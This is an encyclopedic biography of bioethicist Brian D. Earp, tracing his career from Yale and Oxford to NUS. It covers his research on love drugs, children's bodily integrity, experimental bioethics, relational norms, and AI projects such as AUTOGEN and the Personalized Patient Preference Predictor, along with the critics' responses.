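# Brian D. Earp: career and path into AI ethics

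## Where did Brian D. Earp study and work before moving to Singapore?

Brian D. Earp is an American philosopher, psychologist and bioethicist who works as Associate Professor of Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Earp has been one of three editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* since 2025, according to a June 2025 press release from NUS Medicine, the university's medical school. Earp became known for writing about love, sex, children's bodily integrity and the reliability of published science, and began publishing on generative AI in 2023.

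Earp's training and jobs span bioethics, practical ethics and moral psychology, and he trained both to argue about moral questions and to study how people judge them. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Practical ethics is broader and applies moral philosophy to real decisions of any kind. Moral psychology investigates how people judge right and wrong, whether or not their judgments are sound. For example, a survey of what the public thinks about switching off a ventilator belongs to moral psychology, while an argument about whether a doctor may do it belongs to bioethics.

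### Yale and John Bargh's laboratory

In the *APA Member Interview* (2022) on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), Earp recalled first encountering philosophy as an academic subject in a "great books" course in the first year at Yale. Earp also mentioned working as a professional actor and singer for about ten years, starting right after high school. That work must have overlapped with Earp's studies for some time, since Earp already held a Yale scholarship in 2006.

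The fullest record of these years is Earp's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). Earp graduated in 2010 with a BA in cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, with a concentration in philosophy. As a student, Earp was president of the Yale Philosophy Society and edited both the *Yale Philosophy Review* and a journal of undergraduate research in psychology.

In 2008 and 2009 Earp managed social psychologist John Bargh's lab at Yale, the Automaticity in Cognition, Motivation, and Evaluation Lab. "Automaticity" refers to mental processes that run without a person deliberately starting them. The job was full-time and paid, and it combined research with administration. Earp held it before finishing the degree, which suggests a year away from classes, though Earp's CV lists no formal break. Earp later co-wrote a 2019 paper with Bargh and others on gender bias in judgments of children's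 pain, which is listed on Earp's NUS Medicine profile.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Earp went to New College, Oxford, in 2010 on a Henry Fellowship, which pays for a year of study. Earp was an alternate for a Fulbright award and withdrew to accept the fellowship. Earp received an MSc in 2011, in psychological research according to Earp's CV and in experimental psychology according to NUS Medicine.

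Earp moved into ethics through a job in 2011, when he became a Research Associate at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a research centre in the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher and doctor Julian Savulescu had founded it in 2003, according to NUS Medicine's *Professor Julian Savulescu* (2025). It is named after its funder, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese non-profit. The centre was an obvious place for someone with a psychology degree and an interest in moral questions, and Earp kept a post there for the next thirteen years.

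Earp gives 2013 as the year of promotion from Research Associate to Research Fellow, but other biographies conflict with this. The Brocher Foundation's *Brian Earp*, a profile for a research stay in August 2016, still lists Earp as a Research Associate, and The Conversation gives that title from 2011 onward with no later change. Earp or someone else probably reused an old biography.

Earp also had two employers in Oxford besides the Uehiro Centre. From 2011 to 2013 Earp was a consultant researcher at the university's Institute for Science and Ethics, and from 2013 to 2016 an affiliated researcher at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, which dealt with the ethics of brain science and its uses. Earp's CV marks both of these posts as part-time and paid, but has no such note for the posts at the Uehiro Centre. The early years there may have been closer to an affiliation than a salaried job, which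 would help to explain how Earp could hold the title while living elsewhere.

Earp took an MPhil in the history, philosophy and sociology of science, technology and medicine at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2014. People in this field ask how scientific knowledge comes about and when it deserves belief, a question Earp has kept returning to. In *Brian D. Earp*, a first-person profile published by Oxford Sparks, Earp described working on replication in psychology, which tests whether a second team that repeats a study gets the same result, and asked, "How do we know which published findings are trustworthy?"

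By 2015, Earp had three degrees, in cognitive science, psychological methods and the study of science itself. He did not yet have a doctorate or a degree in philosophy proper.

### The Hastings Center and the return to Yale

Earp worked at The Hastings Center in Garrison, New York, from September 2015 to August 2016 as its first Presidential Scholar, a full-time visiting post. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychoanalyst Willard Gaylin founded the center in 1969, when bioethics hardly existed as a discipline. In *Who We Are*, the center describes itself as the oldest independent institute of its kind in the world. It was first called the Institute for the Study of Ethics and the Life Sciences. In its strategic plan for 2025–2029, the center added "for Bioethics" to its current name to make its purpose clearer to outsiders.

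The center was already paying attention to AI when Earp arrived. Gilbert (2016), in *2015 Annual Report*, described a new project, led by the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach, on how to keep autonomous machines under control, and another on whether findings from moral psychology could help people manage their political disagreements. The center was also preparing a casebook on the care of ageing patients with the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at NUS, where Earp now works. Earp's own subjects that year were different. Earp spent the final month, August 2016, at the Brocher Foundation in Geneva, on a project about the science, politics and ethics of male circumcision.

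More importantly, the Hastings year gave Earp a way back to Yale. Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics hosted the fellowship jointly with Hastings, its standing partner in the Yale-Hastings Program in Ethics and Health Policy. Callahan and David H. Smith, then director of the Yale center, signed the partnership agreement on 16 January 2009, as Kram (2009) reported in *The Hastings Center and Yale University Create Joint Ethics and Health Policy Program*. The program is fairly modest. According to The Hastings Center's *A New Partnership in Bioethics*, the two institutions run joint research projects, share library privileges, let student interns spend time at both places and allow Hastings visiting scholars to spend time at Yale. Earp became the program's Associate Director in 2016.

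In the same year Earp had to choose where to do a doctorate. Oxford offered a place in philosophy, with an ethics scholarship at St Anne's College, and Duke University offered one of its most competitive fellowships. Earp turned both down for Yale, where the philosophy and psychology departments had jointly admitted Earp to a PhD in both subjects. The CV gives no reason for the choice, but the joint degree probably appealed to Earp because nearly everything Earp had done since 2008 had involved both disciplines, and the Oxford degree would have been in philosophy alone.

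Earp's two main doctoral advisers were Joshua Knobe, a philosopher, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist who studies moral judgment. Knobe works in experimental philosophy, where researchers run studies on how ordinary people understand concepts such as intention or blame. The committee included the psychologists Margaret Clark and Paul Bloom, and Stephen Latham, director of the Yale bioethics center. As a co-director of the Yale-Hastings Program, Latham was also Earp's senior colleague there at the same time.

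Clark, a member of the committee, studies close relationships and what people in them expect of each other. She and Crockett co-wrote *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* with Earp, McLoughlin and other colleagues. It came out in 2021, the year Earp received the PhD. Earp presented a related model that November. In the abstract (Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, *Special Lunchtime Talk*, 2021), Earp criticised moral psychology because most recent studies had asked people about hypothetical dealings between strangers, as in the trolley problem (may you divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person and not five?), while most moral judgments in real life are about friends, family, bosses and neighbours.

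### Two posts on two continents

The announcement of that talk lists the speaker as "Brian Earp (Yale University)", although the venue was a seminar room at the Oxford centre where Earp had by then held posts for ten years. From 2016 to 2021, Earp was simultaneously a doctoral student at Yale, Associate Director of the Yale-Hastings Program and a Research Fellow at Oxford, and lived in a Yale residential college as a graduate fellow for most of that time. Some of Earp's papers from these years list Oxford and others list Yale, so a change of affiliation between papers does not necessarily indicate a move.

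From 2015, Earp was lead editor of the Oxford centre's *Practical Ethics* blog, alongside the philosophers Roger Crisp and Dominic Wilkinson. Earp also taught at Yale, in courses ranging from "Social Psychology" to "Bioethics and Law", and led an intensive course there on the ethics of human enhancement in the summer of 2019.

After the doctorate, Earp's work shifted towards Oxford. By May 2022 Earp was a Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Centre, and Brasenose College's page *Dr Brian Earp* gives the full title as Senior Research Fellow in Moral Psychology. Earp held a William Golding Junior Research Fellowship at Brasenose at the same time. ("Junior" refers to a type of college post for researchers early in their careers, so one person can hold both fellowships.) Earp also kept the American post, which the Brasenose page lists with the other two.

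Earp also co-founded and co-directed a research group at the centre, according to the Oxford Experimental Bioethics Lab's *Assoc. Prof. Brian D. Earp*. Its members used psychological experiments to study how people judge bioethical questions. Through the group, Earp brought what he had learned in Bargh's laboratory and from Knobe and Crockett into a philosophy faculty. It was his first job specifically to combine psychology with philosophy.

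According to Earp's own biography, the UK Young Academy, a body for early-career researchers under the British Academy and the Royal Society, elected Earp in 2022. The academy's page *Brian D. Earp* lists "Member since 2023", presumably because membership began the year after the vote. On that page, Earp expresses an interest in applying philosophy to "real-world ethical issues that matter to people's lives". Earp and the philosopher John Danaher discussed how Earp's career came about and why academic research should connect with the outside world in *Ethics of Academia (5)*, a 2022 podcast episode from Philosophical Disquisitions.

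### October 2024

On 1 October 2024 the University of Oxford replaced the centre with the Uehiro Oxford Institute, funded by a new gift from the same Japanese foundation, as it announced in *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024). Crisp, Earp's fellow editor on the blog, became the founding director. The institute belongs to Oxford's Humanities Division, whereas the centre had belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024) explained the change as a recognition that ethical problems need several disciplines. The university's announcement names psychology, psychiatry, politics and law as fields for collaboration. Earp had been working in a similar way for years, but moved to Singapore that same October, according to NUS Medicine's notes on two research grants that had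 each been paying for a fifth of Earp's working time. None of the announcements connects the two events, and the timing may be a coincidence.

Earp is still affiliated with Oxford. The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists Earp as a Research Associate, the title Earp started with in 2011.

It is less clear whether Earp also kept the Yale-Hastings post after the move. The Oxford institute's page lists it among the positions Earp held "prior to starting at NUS", but Earp's personal website and NUS Medicine profile list it as current. The website is probably more reliable, because it is Earp's own and includes the 2025 journal editorship, which the Oxford page does not. If the website is right, Earp has been Associate Director for about ten years, through a doctorate, a senior fellowship at Oxford and the move to Singapore.

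## What did Earp study before AI, and with whom?

Before 2023, Earp wrote mostly about bodies and close relationships. Much of this work came out of a collaboration with Julian Savulescu, who founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre and held the university's Chair in Practical Ethics.

Savulescu works on human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve the abilities or lives of people who are not ill. In 2014 Earp, Savulescu, the philosopher Guy Kahane and Anders Sandberg asked, in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, whether a person can sometimes be better off with less of a capacity. Sandberg, who trained in computer science and neuroscience, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the paper's note on contributions, Savulescu conceived the general argument and Earp wrote the first draft. Love was an obvious case, since someone who cannot stop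 loving a violent partner might be better off with a weaker attachment.

### *Love Drugs*

In 2008, before Earp came to Oxford, Savulescu and Sandberg proposed using medicine to strengthen love. In *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)* (2012), Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu blamed high divorce rates largely on a mismatch between what people want from marriage, their evolved psychology and the world they now live in. They suggested that drugs could adjust the psychology without changing the other two, and that some couples with children might have an obligation to take them. Savulescu and Earp later abandoned the claim about obligation, as the philosopher Pilar Lopez-Cantero noted in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice* (2020). She thought such a duty would have put even more pressure on women to hold families together.

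In *Love Drugs* (2020), Earp and Savulescu argue that hormonal contraceptives and antidepressants may already affect desire and attachment, but that researchers usually test drugs on individuals and record only their symptoms. A trial could show that an antidepressant lifts patients' mood without anyone noticing that the patients had lost interest in their partners. Earp and Savulescu want researchers to measure effects on relationships too. If some of those effects prove helpful, they think couples may sometimes be right to seek them on purpose.

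Their main example in the book is an invented couple, Stella and Mario, who have children and still care about each other but have lost the romance in their marriage despite many attempts to revive it. For such couples, Earp and Savulescu consider counselling combined with MDMA (ecstasy), which some therapists used with couples until it became illegal in the 1980s. The treatment might bring Stella and Mario closer, or it might help them see that they should separate and let them do so more kindly. Earp and Savulescu are more doubtful about the hormone oxytocin, because the evidence that it helps real couples has too many gaps.

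Earp and Savulescu also discuss "anti-love drugs", for example for a woman who wants to leave a man who beats her but still feels attached to him. They set three conditions for prescribing one. The feelings must be clearly undesirable, the person must choose the drug voluntarily and with informed consent, and there must be no other way to overcome the feelings without unacceptable consequences. They worry about misuse, especially by people who want to "convert" gay teenagers. In the epilogue they favour "the slow, boring path" of clinical research and regulation.

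Troy Jollimore, who reviewed the book for The Philosophers' Magazine, agreed that the research is worth doing but thought the authors moved too quickly past the difference between treating an illness and enhancing a healthy person. The authors regard the line between medicine and other drugs as a question of values. Jollimore thought there was probably some truth in the common intuition that treatment is easier to justify than enhancement.

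The philosopher Sven Nyholm had already raised a deeper objection to *The Medicalization of Love* (2015), in which Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu argued that bringing love into medicine could turn out well or badly, depending on how it happened. Nyholm thought this focus on consequences missed the point, because people want love for its own sake and not as a means to health or pleasure. He doubts that you are getting the love you wanted if your partner would stop being attached to you without a hormone treatment.

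In *The Medicalization of Love: Response to Critics*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu first questioned whether people have always valued love this way. Many societies treated love with suspicion, and some ancient Greeks considered lovesickness a kind of insanity. They also offered a reply, borrowed from the philosopher Hichem Naar, that grants Nyholm's view of love. We want our partner's affection to come from who we are, but who we are never explains all of it. Background music and romantic weekends help too, and nobody thinks they make the love fake. A drug could help in the same way, say by putting someone in the mood to listen.

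This seems right for a drug that gets a couple talking again. It is a much weaker answer to Nyholm's own example, where the attachment would end if the treatment did. Earp and colleagues quote Naar's remark that he would not want the drug in that case, and they don't dispute it. They therefore defend a narrower claim, that drugs may help love along, which they said was what they had originally meant.

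### Children's bodily integrity

Consent is important in *Love Drugs*, and Earp's work on genital cutting is about children too young to give it. Earp holds that no one should cut a child's genitals without medical need until the child is old enough to decide, and that this standard should apply equally to every child. It rules out ritual cutting of girls, circumcision of boys, and cosmetic surgery on intersex children, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Earp thinks it is inconsistent that doctors in Western countries generally may not even prick a girl's genitals for ritual reasons, while many of them circumcise boys, which removes tissue.

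In 2019 Earp coordinated a joint statement on genital cutting by the Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity, a group of about 90 researchers, in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Earp has also argued that the supposed health benefits of genital cutting are morally irrelevant.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder is one of the main critics, and wrote one of three published responses to a 2016 paper by Earp on the subject. Shweder also wants consistency, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that a society that permits the circumcision of boys should permit comparably minor cutting of girls. Since both positions are consistent, Earp also has to show that a child's future choice about their own body outweighs the parents' religious or cultural reasons, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

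The judges of the 2020 John Maddox Prize, which the charity Sense about Science and the journal *Nature* award for standing up for science, commended Earp for this work. Earp was one of four named finalists. Anthony Fauci and Salim Abdool Karim shared the prize for their work on COVID-19.

### Bioxphi: experiments on moral judgment

Earp also wrote about the many published psychology findings that failed to replicate, and was later one of the main writers on a large project about how well findings in experimental philosophy replicate.

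Experimental philosophical bioethics, or bioxphi, grew out of experimental philosophy and empirical bioethics. Empirical bioethicists collect data on the views of patients, doctors and others. Bioxphi researchers study what leads people to judge realistic medical or scientific cases as they do. They usually write two versions of a story that differ in one detail, and give each participant one version at random. If the two groups judge the story differently on average, the changed detail is probably the reason.

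Earp worked with Bargh and others on a study of children's pain that used the same logic, with a video in place of a story. In *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) describe how all the viewers watched the same young child have a finger pricked for a blood sample and could not tell the child's sex by looking. Viewers who were told the child was called Samuel thought the child was in more pain than those who were told the name was Samantha.

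Earp won a $15,000 grant from Yale's Whitney Humanities Center to organise the first international workshop on bioxphi, held at Yale in 2019. A position statement followed in 2020, with Earp as first of 24 authors. Savulescu signed it, as did Knobe and Latham from Earp's doctoral committee. Earp's CV describes the workshop as laying the foundation for a new discipline, which is a little generous, since the methods came from psychology and experimental philosophy. But *Digital bioethics* (2026), an outside survey of digital methods in the field, does credit Earp and colleagues with proposing the framework. It also cautions that studies like these mostly measure how people respond to written stories, which may differ from how they would respond in a hospital.

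Earp and colleagues say plainly that something isn't acceptable just because most people think it is. They think a judgment that people make consistently deserves some weight, but other reasons can override it. In experiments by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, for example, ordinary people tended to think that someone could give meaningful consent even after being deceived. Under medical ethics and the law, deception generally invalidates consent. The finding does not make it right to deceive patients, but it might be a reason to instruct jurors more carefully, to change the legal concept of consent, or to adjust both the legal concept and the ordinary one.

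An experiment can also give us a reason to distrust a judgment, as with Samuel and Samantha. The ratings show that the child's name made a difference. To conclude that they are a bad guide to treatment, we also need the premise that the name should make no difference, which the ratings can't establish.

Earp and Savulescu later used the method on their own proposal. Other researchers had asked the public about a "revolutionary pill" that always brings about love, and people found it less acceptable than psychological therapy, partly because the resulting love seemed less authentic. Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues (2024) thought this pill had little to do with what the book proposes. In *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy*, they described more realistic options, such as couples therapy with MDMA, and people rated these as much more acceptable and the love as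 more authentic. These results don't answer Nyholm's objection.

### The relational norms model

Earp worked with Savulescu, Kahane and others on how people respond to dilemmas like the trolley problem. Earp's later doctoral work with Clark and Crockett was about people who know each other, and it produced a theory of everyday moral judgment. For example, most of us severely blame a mother who doesn't feed her hungry child. We don't usually blame a restaurant owner for not feeding someone who can't pay, although both have food and leave someone hungry.

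Relational norms are expectations about how the partners in a given kind of relationship should treat each other. Adapting work by the psychologist Daphne Bugental, Earp and colleagues described four functions that a relationship between two people can serve:

- **Care:** meeting the other person's needs without expecting anything in return.
- **Reciprocity**, which they later called **transaction:** coordinating between people of equal standing, for instance by returning favours or sharing costs.
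- **Hierarchy:** coordinating between people with unequal power or authority.
- **Mating:** finding and keeping a sexual partner, and ultimately having children.

Most relationships serve several functions to different degrees. The central idea of the model is that people judge an act more harshly the more it damages a function they expect that relationship to serve. Ignoring a reasonable order from your boss is worse than ignoring one from your housemate, because we expect hierarchy at work but not between housemates.

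The researchers tested this in two main studies, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, and registered their plans for both in advance. In the first, 423 people in the United States, a sample representative of the country by age, race and gender, considered 20 kinds of relationship. They rated how far an ideal relationship of each kind should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should).

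People expected a lot from romantic partners, with average ratings of 92 for care, 95 for mating and 85 for reciprocity. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity but 25 for care. For a boss and employee, hierarchy scored 85, care 8 and mating −92. People agreed most about mating and least about hierarchy.

To get examples of bad behaviour for the second study, the researchers wrote 86 short descriptions of acts. Fifteen trained judges rated how far each act would weaken or strengthen each function, leaving aside whether it was wrong. The researchers then chose 12 acts, three for each function. All were fairly mild, such as walking away from someone who is crying.

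A new group of 1,320 Americans then judged the acts. The researchers assigned each person one of ten relationships and asked them to rate how wrong each of the 12 acts would be in that relationship, from 0 to 100. One question was about someone who keeps checking their phone while their romantic partner tells a sad personal story. These participants heard nothing about the four functions, so they could not apply the theory.

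The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments. Earp and colleagues report that these expectations accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in average wrongness ratings, in a model that also included how unusual each act was and how specifically it damaged one function. Expectations alone accounted for 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for unusualness alone, so people were not just condemning whatever was unusual.

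The researchers also compared the model with simpler explanations based on how close two people are, how much they affect each other's lives, or whether they are related. A third group rated the ten relationships on the first two factors, and the researchers worked out genetic relatedness themselves. None of the three factors significantly predicted the wrongness ratings, while the relational norms still did. The third group had only 85 people after the researchers excluded 64 others, but including everyone gave substantially the same result.

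Under the model, people who expect similar things of two relationships should also judge wrongs in them similarly. This was true overall (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and for care, mating and, more weakly, hierarchy, but not for reciprocity. The researchers suspected that "reciprocity" covered two different things. Business partners keep track of who owes what, whereas friends try to meet each other's needs and expect the same in return. Reciprocity was later renamed "transaction", which fits only the first of these.

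Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, fixed many reporting errors, none of which changed the conclusions. The most confusing error reversed a result. People judged acts more harshly when they damaged several functions at once, but the original paper said people were harsher about acts aimed specifically at one.

All the participants lived in the United States, and expectations differ between cultures. The paper cites older research in which Hindu participants in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than participants in New Haven did. The paper's own studies also asked only about wrongdoing, so they don't show when people deserve praise. The model describes what people expect of each other, and as in any bioxphi study, whether a boss deserves deference is a separate moral question.

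### Robots and other technology

Earp was writing about the ethics of machines before 2023. Earp wrote the chapter "Should we campaign against sex robots?" with John Danaher and Anders Sandberg for the book *Robot Sex*, which MIT Press published in 2017. In 2021, Earp wrote an editorial on robots and sexual ethics for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*.

In 2018 Danaher, Nyholm (the critic of love drugs) and Earp published "The quantified relationship", an article on technology for tracking and measuring relationships. It drew 11 published responses. Earp also co-edited a special issue of *Technology in Society* that year and was the journal's assistant editor until 2020.

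Earp's CV lists an even earlier connection, an affiliation with Oxford's Programme on Mind and Machine that came with a part-time post at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics from 2013 to 2016. The CV doesn't describe any work Earp did for the programme, so Earp's publications are better evidence of an interest in machines. They are mostly about technology in people's love and sex lives, which was close to what Earp was already studying with Savulescu.

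## How did Earp come to work on AI in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023 Earp had co-written a paper on who deserves credit for the text such programs produce, and by January 2024 had also co-written two proposals for AI models trained on one person's data. Earp's main collaborator in this work was Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a bioethicist and legal scholar.

Porsdam Mann did military service, studied philosophy, psychology and neuroscience at Cambridge, and took a doctorate there in neuroethics, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New postdoc at CeBIL* (2024). He then held research posts at Harvard Medical School, Copenhagen and Oxford, and began a second doctorate at Oxford, in international human rights law, which he had not finished by early 2024. InterAcademy Partnership's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* lists two later posts, as assistant professor at Copenhagen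 and visiting associate professor at NUS.

There seems to be no published account of how Earp and Porsdam Mann began working together. Savulescu is the most likely link, since Carnegie Council's *Sebastian Porsdam Mann* lists him as a supervisor of Porsdam Mann's Cambridge doctorate.

Neither Earp nor Porsdam Mann seems to have explained in print why they turned to generative AI, but their papers suggest that they saw chatbots as a new kind of human enhancement, the subject Earp had worked on with Savulescu. In 2018, Porsdam Mann had co-written an article on whether taking modafinil, a drug some people use to think better, is cheating. A similar question arises when a student hands in an essay written by ChatGPT.

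### Credit and blame

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each possible token (usually a word or part of a word) is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and 12 colleagues asked who is responsible for what large language models (LLMs) produce. Philosophers had mostly asked who is to blame when an AI system does harm. The team thought LLMs made credit just as puzzling, and that credit and blame follow different rules. People deserve blame for carelessness alone, even if they meant no harm and put in no work, but to deserve credit they normally need to show some effort or talent, or make some sacrifice.

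Someone who asks ChatGPT for an article on a medicine and posts it unchecked is to blame if it is wrong and a reader gets hurt, but deserves little praise if it is right and helps a thousand readers. Earp and his co-authors pointed to the literature on human enhancement for guidance, because it already dealt with how technology affects the credit people deserve in sport and elsewhere.

They worried that if LLMs write the reports at work and people only supervise, the people may still take the blame for mistakes while having less to be proud of. Two of the co-authors, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had already written about such "achievement gaps" in 2021.

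The paper also recommended that journals require authors to say whether and how they had used an LLM and to submit the prompts and the resulting text. The authors did this themselves. They had used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document and then drafted their own manuscript from some of its themes.

### AUTOGEN

The next project began with the practical question of whether an LLM trained on academics' own work could help them write. The method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The model keeps its general command of language but becomes more likely to produce text like the new material. If that material is one person's writing, the model picks up their vocabulary, favourite phrases and the views they often express.

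For *AUTOGEN* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. They trained one copy each on the published work of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, and the fourth on the work of all three. AUTOGEN stands for "AI Unique Tailored Output GENerator".

The team tested the models by giving them the title and abstract of a real or invented paper and having them draft the introduction. They compared the drafts with those of ordinary GPT-3. Many of the AUTOGEN drafts were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas, but their quality was also more uneven and tended to decline in longer texts.

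This informal comparison showed that the idea could work with the technology of the time, but it showed little about how far a reader could rely on it. The authors knew their own styles well, so they were good judges of imitation, but they were not neutral. When OpenAI made fine-tuning available for GPT-3.5, the team rebuilt the models and found that the new ones kept to the right format more consistently and were more coherent over longer passages.

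The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the paper in October 2023 with a set of commentaries. In *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, Erler (2023) worried mainly about how the tool would interact with the pressure on academics to publish. Researchers might produce more and more barely publishable papers, and journals would struggle to find reviewers. Erler also thought AI could make academics think alike, because researchers in a hurry would ask the same chatbot for topics and get similar suggestions. The more they publish this way, the more pressure everyone else faces to do the same.

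Erler thought editors and hiring committees should insist on quality that researchers could reach only by contributing a lot themselves. He preferred this to a ban, partly because nobody could reliably detect AI-written text.

In *The Impact of AUTOGEN and Similar Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Resnik and Hosseini (2023) thought the models would make it easier to repackage old ideas. A model trained on someone's past papers may also repeat their biases, which are hard to spot when they are cultural assumptions or values. Resnik and Hosseini also shared a worry from the original paper that the tool would most help people who had already published the most, since they had the most text to train it on.

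In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues replied that people should treat the output as raw material, an approach they called "co-creation". The user designs the prompts, develops the ideas, checks the facts, edits the draft and takes responsibility for the final text. On this view, a model's mistakes and repetition matter little as long as someone competent catches them.

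They also supported their argument by using LLMs to write parts of the reply. Two other critics had doubted that LLMs could summarise an argument adequately, so the team had Anthropic's Claude 2 write the paragraph summarising those critics' commentary. One of the AUTOGEN models wrote the reply's last sentence.

Co-creation describes responsible use well, but Erler's objection was about the incentives to use AI irresponsibly. The authors largely accepted this and agreed that competition would probably increase. They said the only proper solution was to radically change how universities and funders evaluate research.

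### Does a personalised model earn its user more credit?

Nyholm, who had co-written the credit and blame paper, raised a different problem with AUTOGEN. He thought that if a researcher had experts on their past work write something new, then edited it slightly and signed it, the experts would deserve most of the credit. Similarly, he thought a fully competent AUTOGEN would be more like a co-author than an enhancement of the researcher. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered that heads of biomedical laboratories already work in a similar way, and that an AUTOGEN, unlike a junior colleague, loses nothing if someone else takes the credit. They thought authors should get credit in proportion to their contribution.

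Before Nyholm's commentary appeared, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had already put a related question to the public. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) reports their experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, run between July and September 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had produced the post with a standard LLM, with an LLM fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, or without AI. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

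| Country | Participants | Extra credit for a personalised LLM over a standard one | Extra credit for no AI over a standard LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 14 points | 19 points |
| United States | 463 | 18 points | 25 points |
| China | 603 | 5 points (not significant) | 12 points |
| Singapore | 288 | 18 points | no usable data |

As the team had predicted, people in three of the countries gave Robin clearly more credit for using the personalised model. In Singapore a programming error spoiled the version without AI, so the researchers dropped those results.

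The type of LLM made little difference to blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of LLM than for using none.

Robin got 4 to 7 points less credit with the personalised model than without AI in every country with data. These differences were not statistically significant, although the one in China only just missed significance. Earp and colleagues report that Robin got about as much credit in both cases, which is a little too strong.

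The results don't fit well with the idea of co-creation. Robin did equally little work with both models, so the extra credit must have been for the earlier writing that went into one of them. Many participants mentioned Robin's past skill, creativity or effort when they explained their ratings. They may be wrong about what Robin deserves, but they evidently weren't judging only by Robin's contribution to this post.

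### The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

Earp next proposed applying the same technique to medicine. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called "substituted judgment".

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when the best treatment is unclear. Other writers put surrogates' accuracy higher, at just under 70 per cent. The difference matters because surrogates' accuracy is the standard a machine would have to beat.

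The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed a statistical solution in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds and the treatment they would want in various situations. An algorithm could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. Critics objected that this was the wrong kind of evidence, because even a correct prediction would be based on facts like age and gender and ignore the patient's own reasons.

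Rid and Wendler joined Earp, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and others to propose a version that would meet this objection. The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4) would be an LLM fine-tuned on text by or about one patient.

Their example is S, a married woman of 26 who has a cardiac arrest at home. Doctors resuscitate her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

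The older predictor might indicate that most young women with a background like hers would not want to go on being fed. To build a P4, the hospital would instead collect S's emails, social media posts, medical records and perhaps transcripts of conversations with her doctors. Engineers would fine-tune a model on these, with more passes over the medical material to give it more weight. The doctors would then describe her condition and ask what she would want. The P4 might indicate a high chance that S, unlike most women her age, would want to go on being fed. Ideally it would also estimate how sure she would be and how much she would want her family to decide.

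The family and doctors would treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. But S never agreed to any of this, and the relatives who might give permission for her are the people who disagree. The paper lists several options for such cases, including getting a surrogate's permission, using only public information, and not building a P4. It doesn't choose between them, but it says hospitals should at first follow existing law and ethics.

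People who plan ahead could answer questions about their values while they are well, which would give the model better evidence than old Facebook posts. But anyone willing to do that could also write an advance directive, a set of instructions for their future care. The authors reply that decades of effort have failed to get most people to write one.

### The critics of the P4

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published 15 responses. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin attacked the step from predicting text to predicting preferences. Earp and colleagues had argued that because LLMs are prediction machines, they should be able to predict medical preferences if given good enough data. Sharadin replied that climate models are also prediction machines, but nobody expects them to predict what a patient wants. LLMs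 learn to predict the next token, which is a different task. Their answers can also change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, which is alarming when those answers could inform a decision to let someone die.

Sharadin also objected on moral grounds that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may learn to make people easier to predict, as video recommendations may shape what viewers like. The objection doesn't seem to apply to S, who can no longer form new preferences, but it would apply to people who used a P4 while they were well, for example to draft an advance directive, a use two other commentators suggested.

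In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) feared that a P4 would sound like the patient while repeating whatever view was most common in its original training data. They also noted that LLMs sometimes support both sides of a question, depending on how it is asked, which would make a P4's answers hard to rely on.

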